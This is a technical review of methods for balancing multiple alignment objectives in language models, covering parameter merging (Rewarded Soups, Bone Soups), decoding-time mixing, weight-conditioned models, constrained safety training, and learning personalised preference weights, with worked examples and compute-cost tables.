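With Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets that no method had trained on, HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. It won all six single-objective comparisons, which require no compromise, and five of the eight that tested trade-offs. On HelpSteer2, with helpfulness and harmlessness together, HoE scored 0.66, above the untrained model's 0.63 but below all seven rival methods.

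These results show that local specialists improve on merging across the whole range, but they are weak evidence for the jack-of-all-trades objection, because the only rival language model that took numerical preference weights as input was RiC, which learns by imitation. RiC was even slightly better than HoE at some settings when trading off helpfulness against harmlessness. These two objectives conflict strongly, so the objection predicts that a single model should struggle most with them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared HoE with MAESTRO. HoE also needs a good single-objective expert for every objective, and those may not exist.

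### Rewriting another model's answers: MetaAligner

MetaAligner, which is unrelated to Xu and colleagues' similarly named method, uses a separate model to rewrite the original language model's answers to suit the objectives named in the prompt. Developers can therefore add it to an existing model without retraining that model, but every answer takes about twice as long. According to Li and colleagues, it also can't follow arbitrary preference weights.

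In tests on the prompts from Personalized Soups, rewriting for helpfulness raised the helpfulness score from 1.15 to 1.48. Rewriting for harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from 0.85 to 0.63, and rewriting for humour lowered the humour score from −0.83 to −0.93. The pattern was the same on HelpSteer2.

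## Does averaging parameters reach the best trade-offs?

Merging is cheap once the experts exist, but it may not give users the best trade-offs. The case for Rewarded Soups has four premises:

- Experts trained from the same reference model stay close together in their parameters.
- Averaging experts that are close together loses little performance.
- The averaged models cover the whole Pareto front.
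- A user's preference weights are the right merging coefficients.

Linear mode connectivity means that models fine-tuned on different rewards stay close in parameter space and that averaging their parameters loses little reward. Rame and colleagues also hypothesise, more strongly, that the averaged models cover the Pareto front. The assumption that the averaging coefficients should equal the user's preference weights matters only if developers use those weights directly instead of searching for better coefficients.

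### A two-parameter example

A small example from *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these claims. The "model" has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and there are two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The expert for the first reward is at (1, 1) and the expert for the second is at (3, −1). Each scores zero on its own reward, which is the maximum. Both rewards fall equally fast as *x* moves away from its best value, but the second falls four times as steeply in *y*. For a user with equal preference weights, the best *x* is halfway between the experts, while the best *y* is closer to the second expert's. Setting the slope of the total reward in *y* to zero gives (*y* − 1) + 4(*y* + 1) = 0, so *y* = −0.6. Merging must use the same coefficients for both parameters, so equal coefficients give *y* = 0.

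| Model | Parameters | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Expert 2 | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Merge with copied preference weights | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

Connectivity holds here, since the equal merge scores −2 and −5, well above the experts' average scores of −4 and −10. But the merged models do not cover the front. A model at about (1.6, −0.26) scores −1.96 and −4.13, which beats the equal merge on both rewards. It is the best model for preference weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so ideal MORLHF training would find it. The curve of best models touches the line between the experts only at its two ends, so for every merge in between, some other model scores higher on both rewards.

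Xie and colleagues (not the UniARM team) conclude that merging with preference weights does not reliably approximate the best solution. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that most of the shortfall comes from the choice of coefficient. The equal merge falls 0.9 short of the best model, but a better coefficient recovers 0.64 of that, so only 0.26 is due to averaging itself.

The coefficient is poor because the rewards are on different scales. Using the wrong expert lowers the second reward by 20 points but the first by only 8. If developers rescale both rewards so that each expert scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other's, using the preference weights as merging coefficients gives the best merge for every user. With equal weights, this merge scores 0.75, compared with 0.775 for the best model. But rescaling also changes what a preference weight of 0.5 means, so the merge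 is optimised for a slightly different trade-off from the one the user was asked about.

### Why the optimum can lie outside the averages

Language models' training objectives are not quadratic and include a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues proved that under this penalty, too, merging models may not produce the best policy for a user, whatever the coefficients.

The counterexample has three possible responses and three rewards, each of which gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others. The reference model is equally likely to give any response, and β = 1. The ideal expert for each reward therefore has a logit of 1 for the rewarded response and 0 for the others. The network computes each logit as the product of two parameters, which are both 1 for the rewarded response and both 0 for the others. Merging the experts with coefficients λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and λ<sub>3</sub> makes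 both parameters for response *i* equal to λ<sub>i</sub>, so its logit becomes λ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

A user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the same constant to all three would also work, because only the differences between logits matter. The merging coefficients would have to be the square roots of the logits, which are 0, 0.58 and 0.82. These sum to 1.39, and adding a positive constant to the logits only makes the sum larger. Merging coefficients must sum to 1, so no merge gives this user the optimal policy.

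The merged model still comes fairly close to the optimum. Using the preference weights as the merging weights gives the three responses probabilities of 27, 30 and 42 percent, compared with 23, 32 and 45 percent at the optimum. On the training objective, which is the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, the reference model scores 0.333, the merge 0.365 and the optimum 0.370, so the merge achieves 87 percent of the possible improvement over the reference model.

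Merging is equivalent to MOD if the experts differ only in their last layer and that layer is a linear map from the network's internal state to the logits, because averaging the layer's parameters then also averages the logits. In this case, the preference weights are exactly the right coefficients for ideal experts. But ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers, including ones where the network multiplies parameters together, as in the counterexample.

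Attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others, multiply a query by a key, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. But averaging a layer with its sign-reversed copy cancels both the query and the key to zero. Averaging the two matrices of low-rank adapters separately can cause the same cancellation.

Shi and colleagues tried this on T5-large models trained for relevance and factuality on Wu and colleagues' question-answering task. Merging and MOD performed about equally well at first. The researchers then reversed these signs in the last two layers of one expert. This did not change the expert's answers, but merging then performed noticeably worse than MOD.

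Defenders of merging can reply that this experiment is contrived, because experts fine-tuned from one reference model begin with the same signs and there is no reason to expect training to reverse a whole layer. Still, the experiment shows that merging depends on how each expert's parameters are arranged as well as on how the expert behaves, so a shared starting point is essential.

Defenders of merging reply more broadly that these proofs show that failures exist, but not that they are common or large. Rame and colleagues' bound on the loss from merging also implies that merging is nearly optimal when the rewards have similar curvatures. But the bound assumes quadratic rewards and the best merging coefficients, so the size of the loss in a language model has to be measured.

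### Bone Soups: experts trained on mixed rewards

Xie and colleagues' remedy keeps the averaging but changes the experts. Each expert trains on a mixture of all the rewards, with a main share *b* for one of them and the rest divided equally among the others. For two objectives, the mixtures form the columns of a matrix:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} b & 1-b \\ 1-b & b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B\lambda = w, \qquad \lambda = B^{-1}w$$

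The merging coefficients λ are chosen so that the average of the experts' reward mixtures, weighted by λ, equals the user's preference weights *w*. Rewarded Soups is the case *b* = 1, where λ = *w*.

In the two-parameter example, setting *b* = 0.6 puts the experts at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Both are already good compromises, and the straight line between them stays close to the curve of best models. The equal merge is at (2, −0.58) and scores −2.601, almost exactly the optimum.

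Users with strong preferences get worse results. A user who cares only about the first objective has preference weights outside the range of the two mixtures, so one of the coefficients must be negative. The table shows the results for this user and for one with equal preference weights.

| Main share *b* | Average reward, equal weights | First reward, all weight on it | Coefficients for the second user |
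|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Rewarded Soups) | −3.50 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.8 | −2.66 | −0.50 | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −2.60 | −0.87 | 3 and −2 |

By this arithmetic, Bone Soups performs somewhat worse at the extremes but reaches better compromises. In Xie and colleagues' question-answering experiments, however, the merges at the extremes outperformed the single-objective experts even on those experts' own objectives.

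The training records show that the expert trained on factuality alone moved away from the reference model faster than experts that also received other rewards, so it reached the limit on KL divergence sooner and had to stop early. The other experts trained more steadily and ended up more factual. This weakens Rewarded Soups' assumption that training on one reward gives the best model for that reward. Bone Soups' advantage may therefore come partly from better experts and only partly from better interpolation between them.

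The experiments used T5-large for question answering and LLaMA-2-7B for the assistant and summary tasks. The table gives hypervolumes, for which higher is better.

| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness–harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness–humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Summary quality–faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Factuality–relevance | 0.28 | not tested | 0.35 |
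| Completeness–relevance | 0.82 | not tested | 0.86 |
| Factuality–completeness | 0.17 | not tested | 0.20 |

Bone Soups led both methods on every trade-off, although RiC had a higher hypervolume on summaries, at 1.23. On question answering, the lead over Rewarded Soups held across three random seeds. GPT-4 also preferred Bone Soups' answers on the trade-off between factuality and relevance, but no people judged the answers.

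When Xie and colleagues kept the mixed experts but used the preference weights directly as coefficients, the result was worse than Rewarded Soups on the trade-off between factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two question-answering trade-offs. This is predictable, because a user with an extreme preference then gets one of the mixed experts, which is already a compromise, so the coefficients have to be chosen to match the experts.

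The exact mixture matters less. The researchers tested eight random mixing matrices alongside their own three, and all eleven beat Rewarded Soups on all three trade-offs. One random matrix had the same average rank as the *b* = 0.7 version.

In its final step, Bone Soups also moves the merged model 10 to 50 percent further from the reference model. This improved the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the LLaMA-2 results may overstate the benefit of the mixed experts alone.

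### Sensitivity to the mixing parameter

Developers have to choose *b* before full training. Xie and colleagues trained experts with *b* set to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and kept the value with the highest hypervolume. On question answering, this was 0.6 for all three trade-offs. After full training, 0.6 had the highest hypervolume on only one of them, though the differences were small and every setting beat Rewarded Soups. The researchers concluded that the method is robust to the choice of *b*.

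Lee and colleagues found otherwise on the assistant task, where the front collapsed at *b* = 0.6. The coefficients in the table may explain this. At *b* = 0.6 they are 3 and −2, so the merge adds twice the difference between the experts to the first expert. When both experts train on nearly the same reward, much of that difference may be random variation from training, which the merge magnifies along with the useful part. At *b* = 0.8, the merge adds a third of the difference. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 for their main comparison.

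### What the measured fronts show

Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the reference point and the scale of the rewards. Comparisons within a paper are safer, and several papers tested the same methods on similar tasks with 7- or 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

Rewarded Soups and MOD both combine single-objective experts, so comparing them isolates the effect of averaging parameters instead of predictions. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the two methods' hypervolumes never differed by more than 0.03. Shi and colleagues found a clearer advantage for MOD on the assistant task, though Rewarded Soups did better at some preference weights.

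Li and colleagues, who developed HoE, also found that MOD did better than Rewarded Soups. With Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets that the models had not trained on, MOD scored 0.03 to 0.27 points higher in all eight tests that combined two or three of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. On HelpSteer's five objectives, weighted equally, MOD was better on four and Rewarded Soups was marginally better on coherence. Averaging parameters seems to lose something compared with blending predictions, but the amount varies a great deal.

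The choice of experts has a more consistent effect. Lee and colleagues compared Rewarded Soups with Bone Soups on LLaMA-2-7B without the final extrapolation step, so that step cannot explain the results. The table gives the average weighted total over eleven settings of the preference weights and five training runs. MAESTRO, the single model given the preference weights in its prompt, shows what direct training on compromises can achieve.

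| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness–helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Humour–helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Summary quality–faithfulness | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Mixed experts did better than single-objective experts in every row. On summaries, merging mixed experts did at least as well as direct training. On the two assistant trade-offs, where the objectives conflict more, MAESTRO did clearly better, and its front lay outside both merged fronts. This is good evidence that a model of the same size could reach better trade-offs than the merged models did.

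MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups is weaker evidence that averaging parameters caused the difference. MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective, while merged models receive no such descriptions. When the researchers removed them, MAESTRO's fronts covered less of the extremes. The learning rate also shifted both methods' fronts, although MAESTRO stayed ahead at all three rates tested.

Comparisons with MORLHF would be more direct, but the published ones are hard to use. Xie and colleagues report a lower hypervolume for MORLHF than for Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of question-answering objectives. However, the MORLHF fronts had only two or three points, while the Rewarded Soups fronts had ten or eleven, and adding points to a front can raise its hypervolume but never lower it. With all three objectives together, MORLHF's front dominated that of Rewarded Soups, and Bone Soups' front dominated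 MORLHF's. Bone Soups' advantage over MORLHF is another sign that real MORLHF runs fall short of the ideal.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these comparisons used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well merging works on current large models. A decisive test would start from one such model and two strongly conflicting objectives. Researchers would train separate models at perhaps nine preference weights, with several random seeds for each, as well as single-objective and mixed experts. All of them would need the same data, KL penalty and amount of tuning.

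The researchers would then score merges over a fine grid of coefficients, using human raters and reward models not used in training. If some directly trained model beat every merge on both objectives, by more than the variation between seeds, the merged models would not cover the Pareto front. If a good merge existed but using the preference weights as coefficients missed it, the problem would be the choice of coefficients, which developers can change without retraining. Running MOD on the same experts would show how much of any remaining loss comes from averaging parameters and how much from the experts themselves.

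The test should also vary how long the experts train. Merging might look nearly optimal after a short run, when the experts' parameters are still close together, but fail after the longer training that a commercial model would receive.

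## Can a person's wishes be written as weights on shared objectives?

Every method so far represents a user as a list of weights on shared objectives. This assumes that satisfaction adds up across objectives, that users will give up some of any objective for enough of another, and that a short list of objectives covers what people disagree about. Only the last assumption has been tested much on real people.

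### When adding up rejects the useful answer

Suppose a patient needs an answer that is both accurate and easy to follow. One answer is accurate but incomprehensible, and scores (1, 0) on the two objectives. Another is clear but wrong, and scores (0, 1). A third is passable on both, scores (0.4, 0.4), and is the only one the patient can use. If *w* is the preference weight on accuracy, the three weighted totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so no preference weights give the passable answer the highest total.

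The table shows the answers' scores under three rules, with equal preference weights. The last row is for a model that gives the two extreme answers equally often.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores | Weighted sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Passable on both (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Clear only (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The two extremes in turn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

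The alternating model averages 0.5 on both objectives, so it dominates the passable answer on average scores, but every response it gives fails the patient. Published Pareto fronts usually plot average scores and would show the alternating model as the better one. For this patient, satisfaction has to be calculated for each response before averaging. A weighted sum doesn't show this difference, because it gives the same result whether the averaging comes first or last.

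Adding a KL penalty doesn't make the MORLHF optimum favour the passable answer. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the optimum gives the passable one at most 31 percent of the time at β = 1 and at most 16 percent at β = 0.1.

The square-root column shows that adding rewards can still work if they are rescaled first. Taking square roots makes the first few points on an objective count for more than later ones, so the passable answer wins. The problem therefore comes partly from the scale of the rewards. Developers could choose a scale on which addition works, but they mostly use whatever scale the reward models come with. The Tchebycheff rule used to train HoE's routers also picks the passable answer here.

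A small experiment by He and colleagues points to another difficulty. People may not intend their preference weights to be used as a weighted sum uses them. The researchers trained a simulated fisherman, who could spend time fishing or gathering wood, on a weighted sum nine times, raising the preference weight on wood from 0.1 to 0.9. One of the two goods dominated the results. That is the correct solution if an hour of fishing always means giving up the same amount of wood, because all the time should then go to whichever good is worth more per hour. But someone who asks for 60 percent wood and 40 percent fish probably wants some of each. MOC, which also pulls the rewards towards the proportions in the preference weights, followed those proportions much more closely.

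### Requirements that a user should not be able to trade away

A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. With preference weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, one extra point of helpfulness offsets the loss of four points of harmlessness. The usual definition of preference weights, which Kim and colleagues also adopt, lets a user set the weight on harmlessness to zero. Most experiments on this trade-off include that setting, and PARM's model listed ways to commit insurance fraud under it.

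*Safe RLHF* (2023) makes harmlessness a limit instead. It trains a reward model *r* on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model *c* on comparisons of harmfulness, then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where τ is the highest average cost allowed. PPO can't handle such a limit directly, so the method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ as training proceeds. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and once the cost is below it, λ falls. At any moment, training is therefore maximising an ordinary weighted sum. If λ settles at 3, the result corresponds to preference weights of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness. What has changed is that the limit determines those numbers and the user can't lower them.

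*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, applied this training to Alpaca-7B. Afterwards, the model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful output received lower scores from a cost model.

The limit applies to the average cost, so the patient's problem recurs. *Safe RLHF* aims for every response to be safe, but nobody can guarantee this for all possible responses, so it limits the mean cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is unsafe. Training also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*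 (2025) proposes a version that meets it with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model frozen and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

A provider could combine limits with personalisation by fixing τ for everyone and letting each user set preference weights over the remaining objectives. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) argues for a similar policy, in which three tiers of restrictions and requirements govern what personalised models may do.

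The first argument for user control concerns who sets the limit. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, object that current RLHF relies on values chosen by a small group of AI researchers. A panel of ordinary people may not solve this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, simulated panels of 100 people choosing one language model for everybody. Panels of white Americans chose models that suited the US sample as a whole, but non-white participants were worse off than when the panel was representative. Refusals also lowered participants' ratings. Cost models make mistakes too. The harmlessness reward model in MAESTRO's tests treated a question about yogurt as dangerous, and a fixed limit would give users no way to get around such an error.

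These objections are strongest for content that affects only the person who asked for it, such as blunt language, and much weaker for help with fraud, which harms someone else. Kirk and colleagues similarly distinguish between preferences that go against a person's own interests and preferences that are incompatible with other people's. A hard limit is easier to justify for the second kind.

### How much disagreement a few dimensions explain

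PRISM is the best source on what real users disagree about. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them to rate how important various qualities were to them in a language model. Participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics of their choice. In each conversation, they scored up to four opening replies from 1 to 100 and explained their favourite by rating the same qualities.

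Participants largely agreed on the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect the user's own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. They also disagreed about creativity and diversity. So a method that lets users weigh helpfulness against factuality may offer a choice that few of them need, while leaving out the qualities they differ on. Participants also differed on which model they preferred. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite of at most 45 percent of the participants who saw it alongside three others.

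If developers can't list the right objectives in advance, they can try to learn them from people's choices. In early 2025, three groups independently proposed nearly the same way of doing this: Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, whose method is called PReF; Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. All three write the reward for user *u* as

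$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

where the base scores φ<sub>j</sub> are the same for everyone and only the coefficients *w<sub>u,j</sub>* are personal. Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each pair of responses, and a mark wherever that person chose between that pair. Training looks for a small number of base scores, and coefficients for each person, that together reproduce the marks. Film recommendation systems use the same idea to guess what someone will like from a few ratings. LoRe requires the coefficients to be proper preference weights, while PReF also allows negative ones.

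This makes the weighted sum less restrictive than it looks. A base score can be any function of a response, including one that is high only when the response is both accurate and clear, as the patient wanted. But the base scores need not mean anything to a user. In PReF, one could replace two of them with their sum and their difference, adjust everyone's coefficients to match, and get the same predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name PReF's dimensions and got sensible labels, such as informal versus formal, but the data came from simulated users who had been built from traits of this sort.

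Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose choices were not in its training data. The table compares how often LoRe and a single reward model for everyone correctly predicted which of two responses a new user preferred.

| Data | New users | Comparisons from each | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
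| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PersonalLLM result is a weak test of the assumption, because each simulated user is a weighted sum of ten reward models by construction. The two results from real people are more informative. On Reddit summaries the gain is small, perhaps because people largely agree about what makes a good summary. On PRISM it is ten points, which is large given only four comparisons per person. Some of that gain may come from a reward that fits the whole population better, rather than from knowing the user. But accuracy kept rising as LoRe received more comparisons from each person, so at least part of the gain comes from learning individual preferences.

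LoRe still predicted 29 percent of PRISM choices incorrectly. Some of those errors must be noise, since people don't always choose consistently, and others may reflect tastes that no shared dimension captures. The two causes can't be separated with the data from these experiments. That would require many people to judge the same pairs, and some pairs twice, whereas PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of the same answers to open-ended questions, and its annotators often disagreed about which answer was better.

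Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on PRISM prompts, going beyond six base scores brought little improvement when each new user supplied 40 comparisons. But they needed overlapping judgements, so they had language models play the participants and fill in the missing choices. Six scores may therefore fit the simulated participants better than the real ones. AI judges can be poor substitutes for people where tastes vary. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge picked the story by a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) in 98.3 percent of pairs. Human readers picked it in 55.2 percent, and they agreed only weakly with one another.

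Experiments by Barreto and colleagues suggest why the usual objectives may not be enough. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Their model learned its own features from choices labelled by user, and after ten choices from a new user it predicted that user's other choices about 70 percent of the time. Features from an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who made each choice, gave no improvement over a single shared reward, even with new coefficients for each user. Pooling the data had apparently averaged away the differences that matter for personalisation. They also derived an error bound that shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows, so a thousand judgements from a thousand people are better training data than a thousand from ten people.

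Poddar and colleagues drop the weighted sum. In their method, variational preference learning, a network converts a few of a user's past choices into a profile, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. The reward can depend on this profile in any way. They simulated one user who cared only about helpfulness and another who cared only about honesty, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. With GPT-2, the method's accuracy was 74.8 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for a shared reward. With four such users, the figures were 61.5 and 53.5 percent.

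The extra flexibility has not improved predictions for real people so far. When Bose and colleagues ran the method on PRISM, it correctly predicted 58.2 percent of new users' choices, fewer than the shared reward did. Weighted sums of learned scores are therefore currently the better-supported model of a user, though mainly because they need so little data from each person.

### Where the preference weights come from

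The simplest way to get preference weights is to ask users for them. But in PRISM, the importance people gave to each quality in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the task design may have contributed to this. Still, weights that users set before seeing any responses seem an unreliable guide to what they will prefer.

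In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead let people correct the system's guesses about their preferences. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. After each choice, the user can see and change the system's inferences, which are written in phrases based on words such as "like" or "indifferent". In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, limiting the model to the named dimensions made its predictions more accurate, and people's corrections could improve them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles.

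Neither experiment involved chatbot responses, which may be harder to describe. The named dimensions captured 14 to 17 percent of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6 percent of the variation among language-model responses. This figure measures variation between responses rather than between people, so the other 94 percent could include many differences that nobody cares about.

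Most systems infer the weights from comparisons alone. Once the base scores are fixed, this is a logistic regression problem with a single best solution. Suppose a user's weight on thoroughness is either 0.8 or 0.2, with the rest on brevity, and the two are equally likely at first. The system shows two answers, one of them two points more thorough and two points less brief. A user at 0.8 picks the thorough answer 77 percent of the time, and a user at 0.2 picks it 23 percent of the time. If the user picks the thorough answer, the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 50 to 77 percent, and after three such choices in a row it reaches 97 percent. If one answer were two points better on both objectives, both kinds of user would pick it equally often, and the system would learn nothing about their weights.

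It therefore pays to choose the questions carefully. PReF looks for the pair of responses about which its current estimate is least certain. With 15 such questions it did as well as with more than 40 random ones. The number needed varies with the method and the data:

- Variational preference learning used 2 to 8 answers from simulated users.
- LoRe had about 4 comparisons per person on PRISM and 50 on Reddit summaries.
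- PReF needed 10 to 20.
- Barreto and colleagues' model adapted well with 30, and more helped only slightly.

Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked them to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. These are old models, and a preference for adverbs is hard to guess, so current models might do better with more natural preferences.

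PReF is the only one of these methods whose developers had real users judge newly written responses. Shenfeld and colleagues gave 28 volunteers 30 prompts each and asked them to choose between two answers to every prompt. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's coefficients. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 57 to 77 percent). This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that preference was due to personalisation. If most of the volunteers shared a taste that GPT-4o's default didn't meet, an answer adapted to a different volunteer might have won nearly as often.

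Fifteen questions is a lot to ask a user before giving the first useful answer, and the results may not last if the user's preferences change. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids questions by predicting preference weights from the prompt. The method uses every reward model to score each response that people preferred in existing data. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then trains a small network to predict these weights for new prompts.

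A high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective mattered, even if the preferred response struck a good balance, as this method assumes. A good answer to a question about boiling eggs might score 2 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness. In its simplest form, the formula would then put 73 percent of the weight on harmlessness, although nothing about the question is dangerous. An objective would also gain weight if its reward model gave high scores to every response.

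The method nevertheless did well in tests. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four objectives, including truthfulness and helpfulness. They then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Qwen won 63.5 percent of comparisons with predicted weights and 44.2 percent with equal weights. Equal weights were a weak baseline, since Qwen had won 48.5 percent before any preference training. The best rival single-objective method won 62.0 percent.

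Predicted weights may be a reasonable default for someone who has expressed no preference. They can't personalise the model, though, because two people who send the same prompt get the same weights.

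## What each approach costs in computing, memory and data

The amount of computing needed for training depends mostly on the number of runs, but a method that takes little computing to train can take a lot to use. All the methods also need labelled data, which published computing totals leave out.

In the table, *n* is the number of objectives and *N* is the number of sets of preference weights a service offers. A pass is one run through a model's layers to compute the next token's probabilities.

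| Approach | Training runs | Models stored | Passes per token | Reward models | A new objective adds | A new user adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | *N* | *N* | 1 | *n* | a reward model and a new set of runs | a run, unless a stored model fits |
| MODPO | *N* | *N* | 1 | *n* − 1 | a reward model and a new set of runs | a run, unless a stored model fits |
| Rewarded Soups | *n* | *n* | 1 | *n* | a reward model and an expert | a merge |
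| MOD | *n* | *n* | *n* | *n* | a reward model and an expert | nothing |
| PARM | 1, for a small model | 1 frozen, 1 small | 1 large, 1 small | 1 | retraining the small model | nothing |
| Weight-conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 1 | *n* | a reward model and a new run | nothing |

The figures for Rewarded Soups and MOD assume that developers train the experts with PPO, which needs separate reward models, unlike DPO. The last column assumes that the service already has the user's preference weights. Bone Soups needs about the same resources as Rewarded Soups until developers add an objective. The new reward changes every reward mixture used to train the Bone Soups experts, so they all need retraining.

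A weight-conditioned model can sometimes handle a new objective without another training run. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then tested it on humour and helpfulness, changing only the instructions in the prompt. They also tried the reverse. The trained models covered most of the new front, a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model covered with the same prompts. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new in each test.

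### Training runs and GPU hours

A grid in steps of 0.1 shares out ten tenths among the objectives. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{10+n-1}{n-1}$$

which gives 11 sets of preference weights for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Merging and MOD need only 2, 3 and 5 experts.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues compared the resources needed to train six methods for trading off harmlessness and helpfulness on the BeaverTails dataset. They trained low-rank adapters for LLaMA-2-7B on an A100 data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

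| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 101.9 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 1 | 20.1 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.5 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both took 9.27 hours per run, and MAESTRO's single run took about as long. MAESTRO therefore saves computing time by needing only one run, since its training steps are no faster. RiC and Panacea also train one model, but they need extra stages or more passes over the data. RiC used a fifth of MORLHF's compute in this comparison, while its developers had estimated about a tenth.

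The figure for Bone Soups is a minimum because it excludes the short trial runs for choosing the mixing parameter *b*. For two objectives, these would add the equivalent of 1.2 full runs, or about 11 GPU hours. MAESTRO's figure could also be higher, because training a model to balance five objectives may take longer than training it to balance two.

MODPO reduces the GPU time for each training run but not the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues needed 4.0 GPU hours per model on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for MORLHF. MODPO is faster because it doesn't generate new answers during training or train a value model, which PPO uses to predict the reward of an unfinished answer. At the safety task's rates, training six MODPO models would take 24 GPU hours. Training two experts for merging would take about 28 with PPO or about 8 with DPO.

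The next table estimates the requirements for larger numbers of objectives, assuming that each run still takes 9.27 hours. It also assumes that a full copy of the model has 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, which takes up 14 GB. Lee and colleagues used adapters of rank 64. If such an adapter covers four square matrices in each of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, it has 67 million parameters and takes up 0.13 GB.

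| Models | GPU hours | Storage, full copies | Storage, one base model plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 experts | 19 | 28 GB | 14.3 GB |
| 11 (grid for two objectives) | 102 | 154 GB | 15.5 GB |
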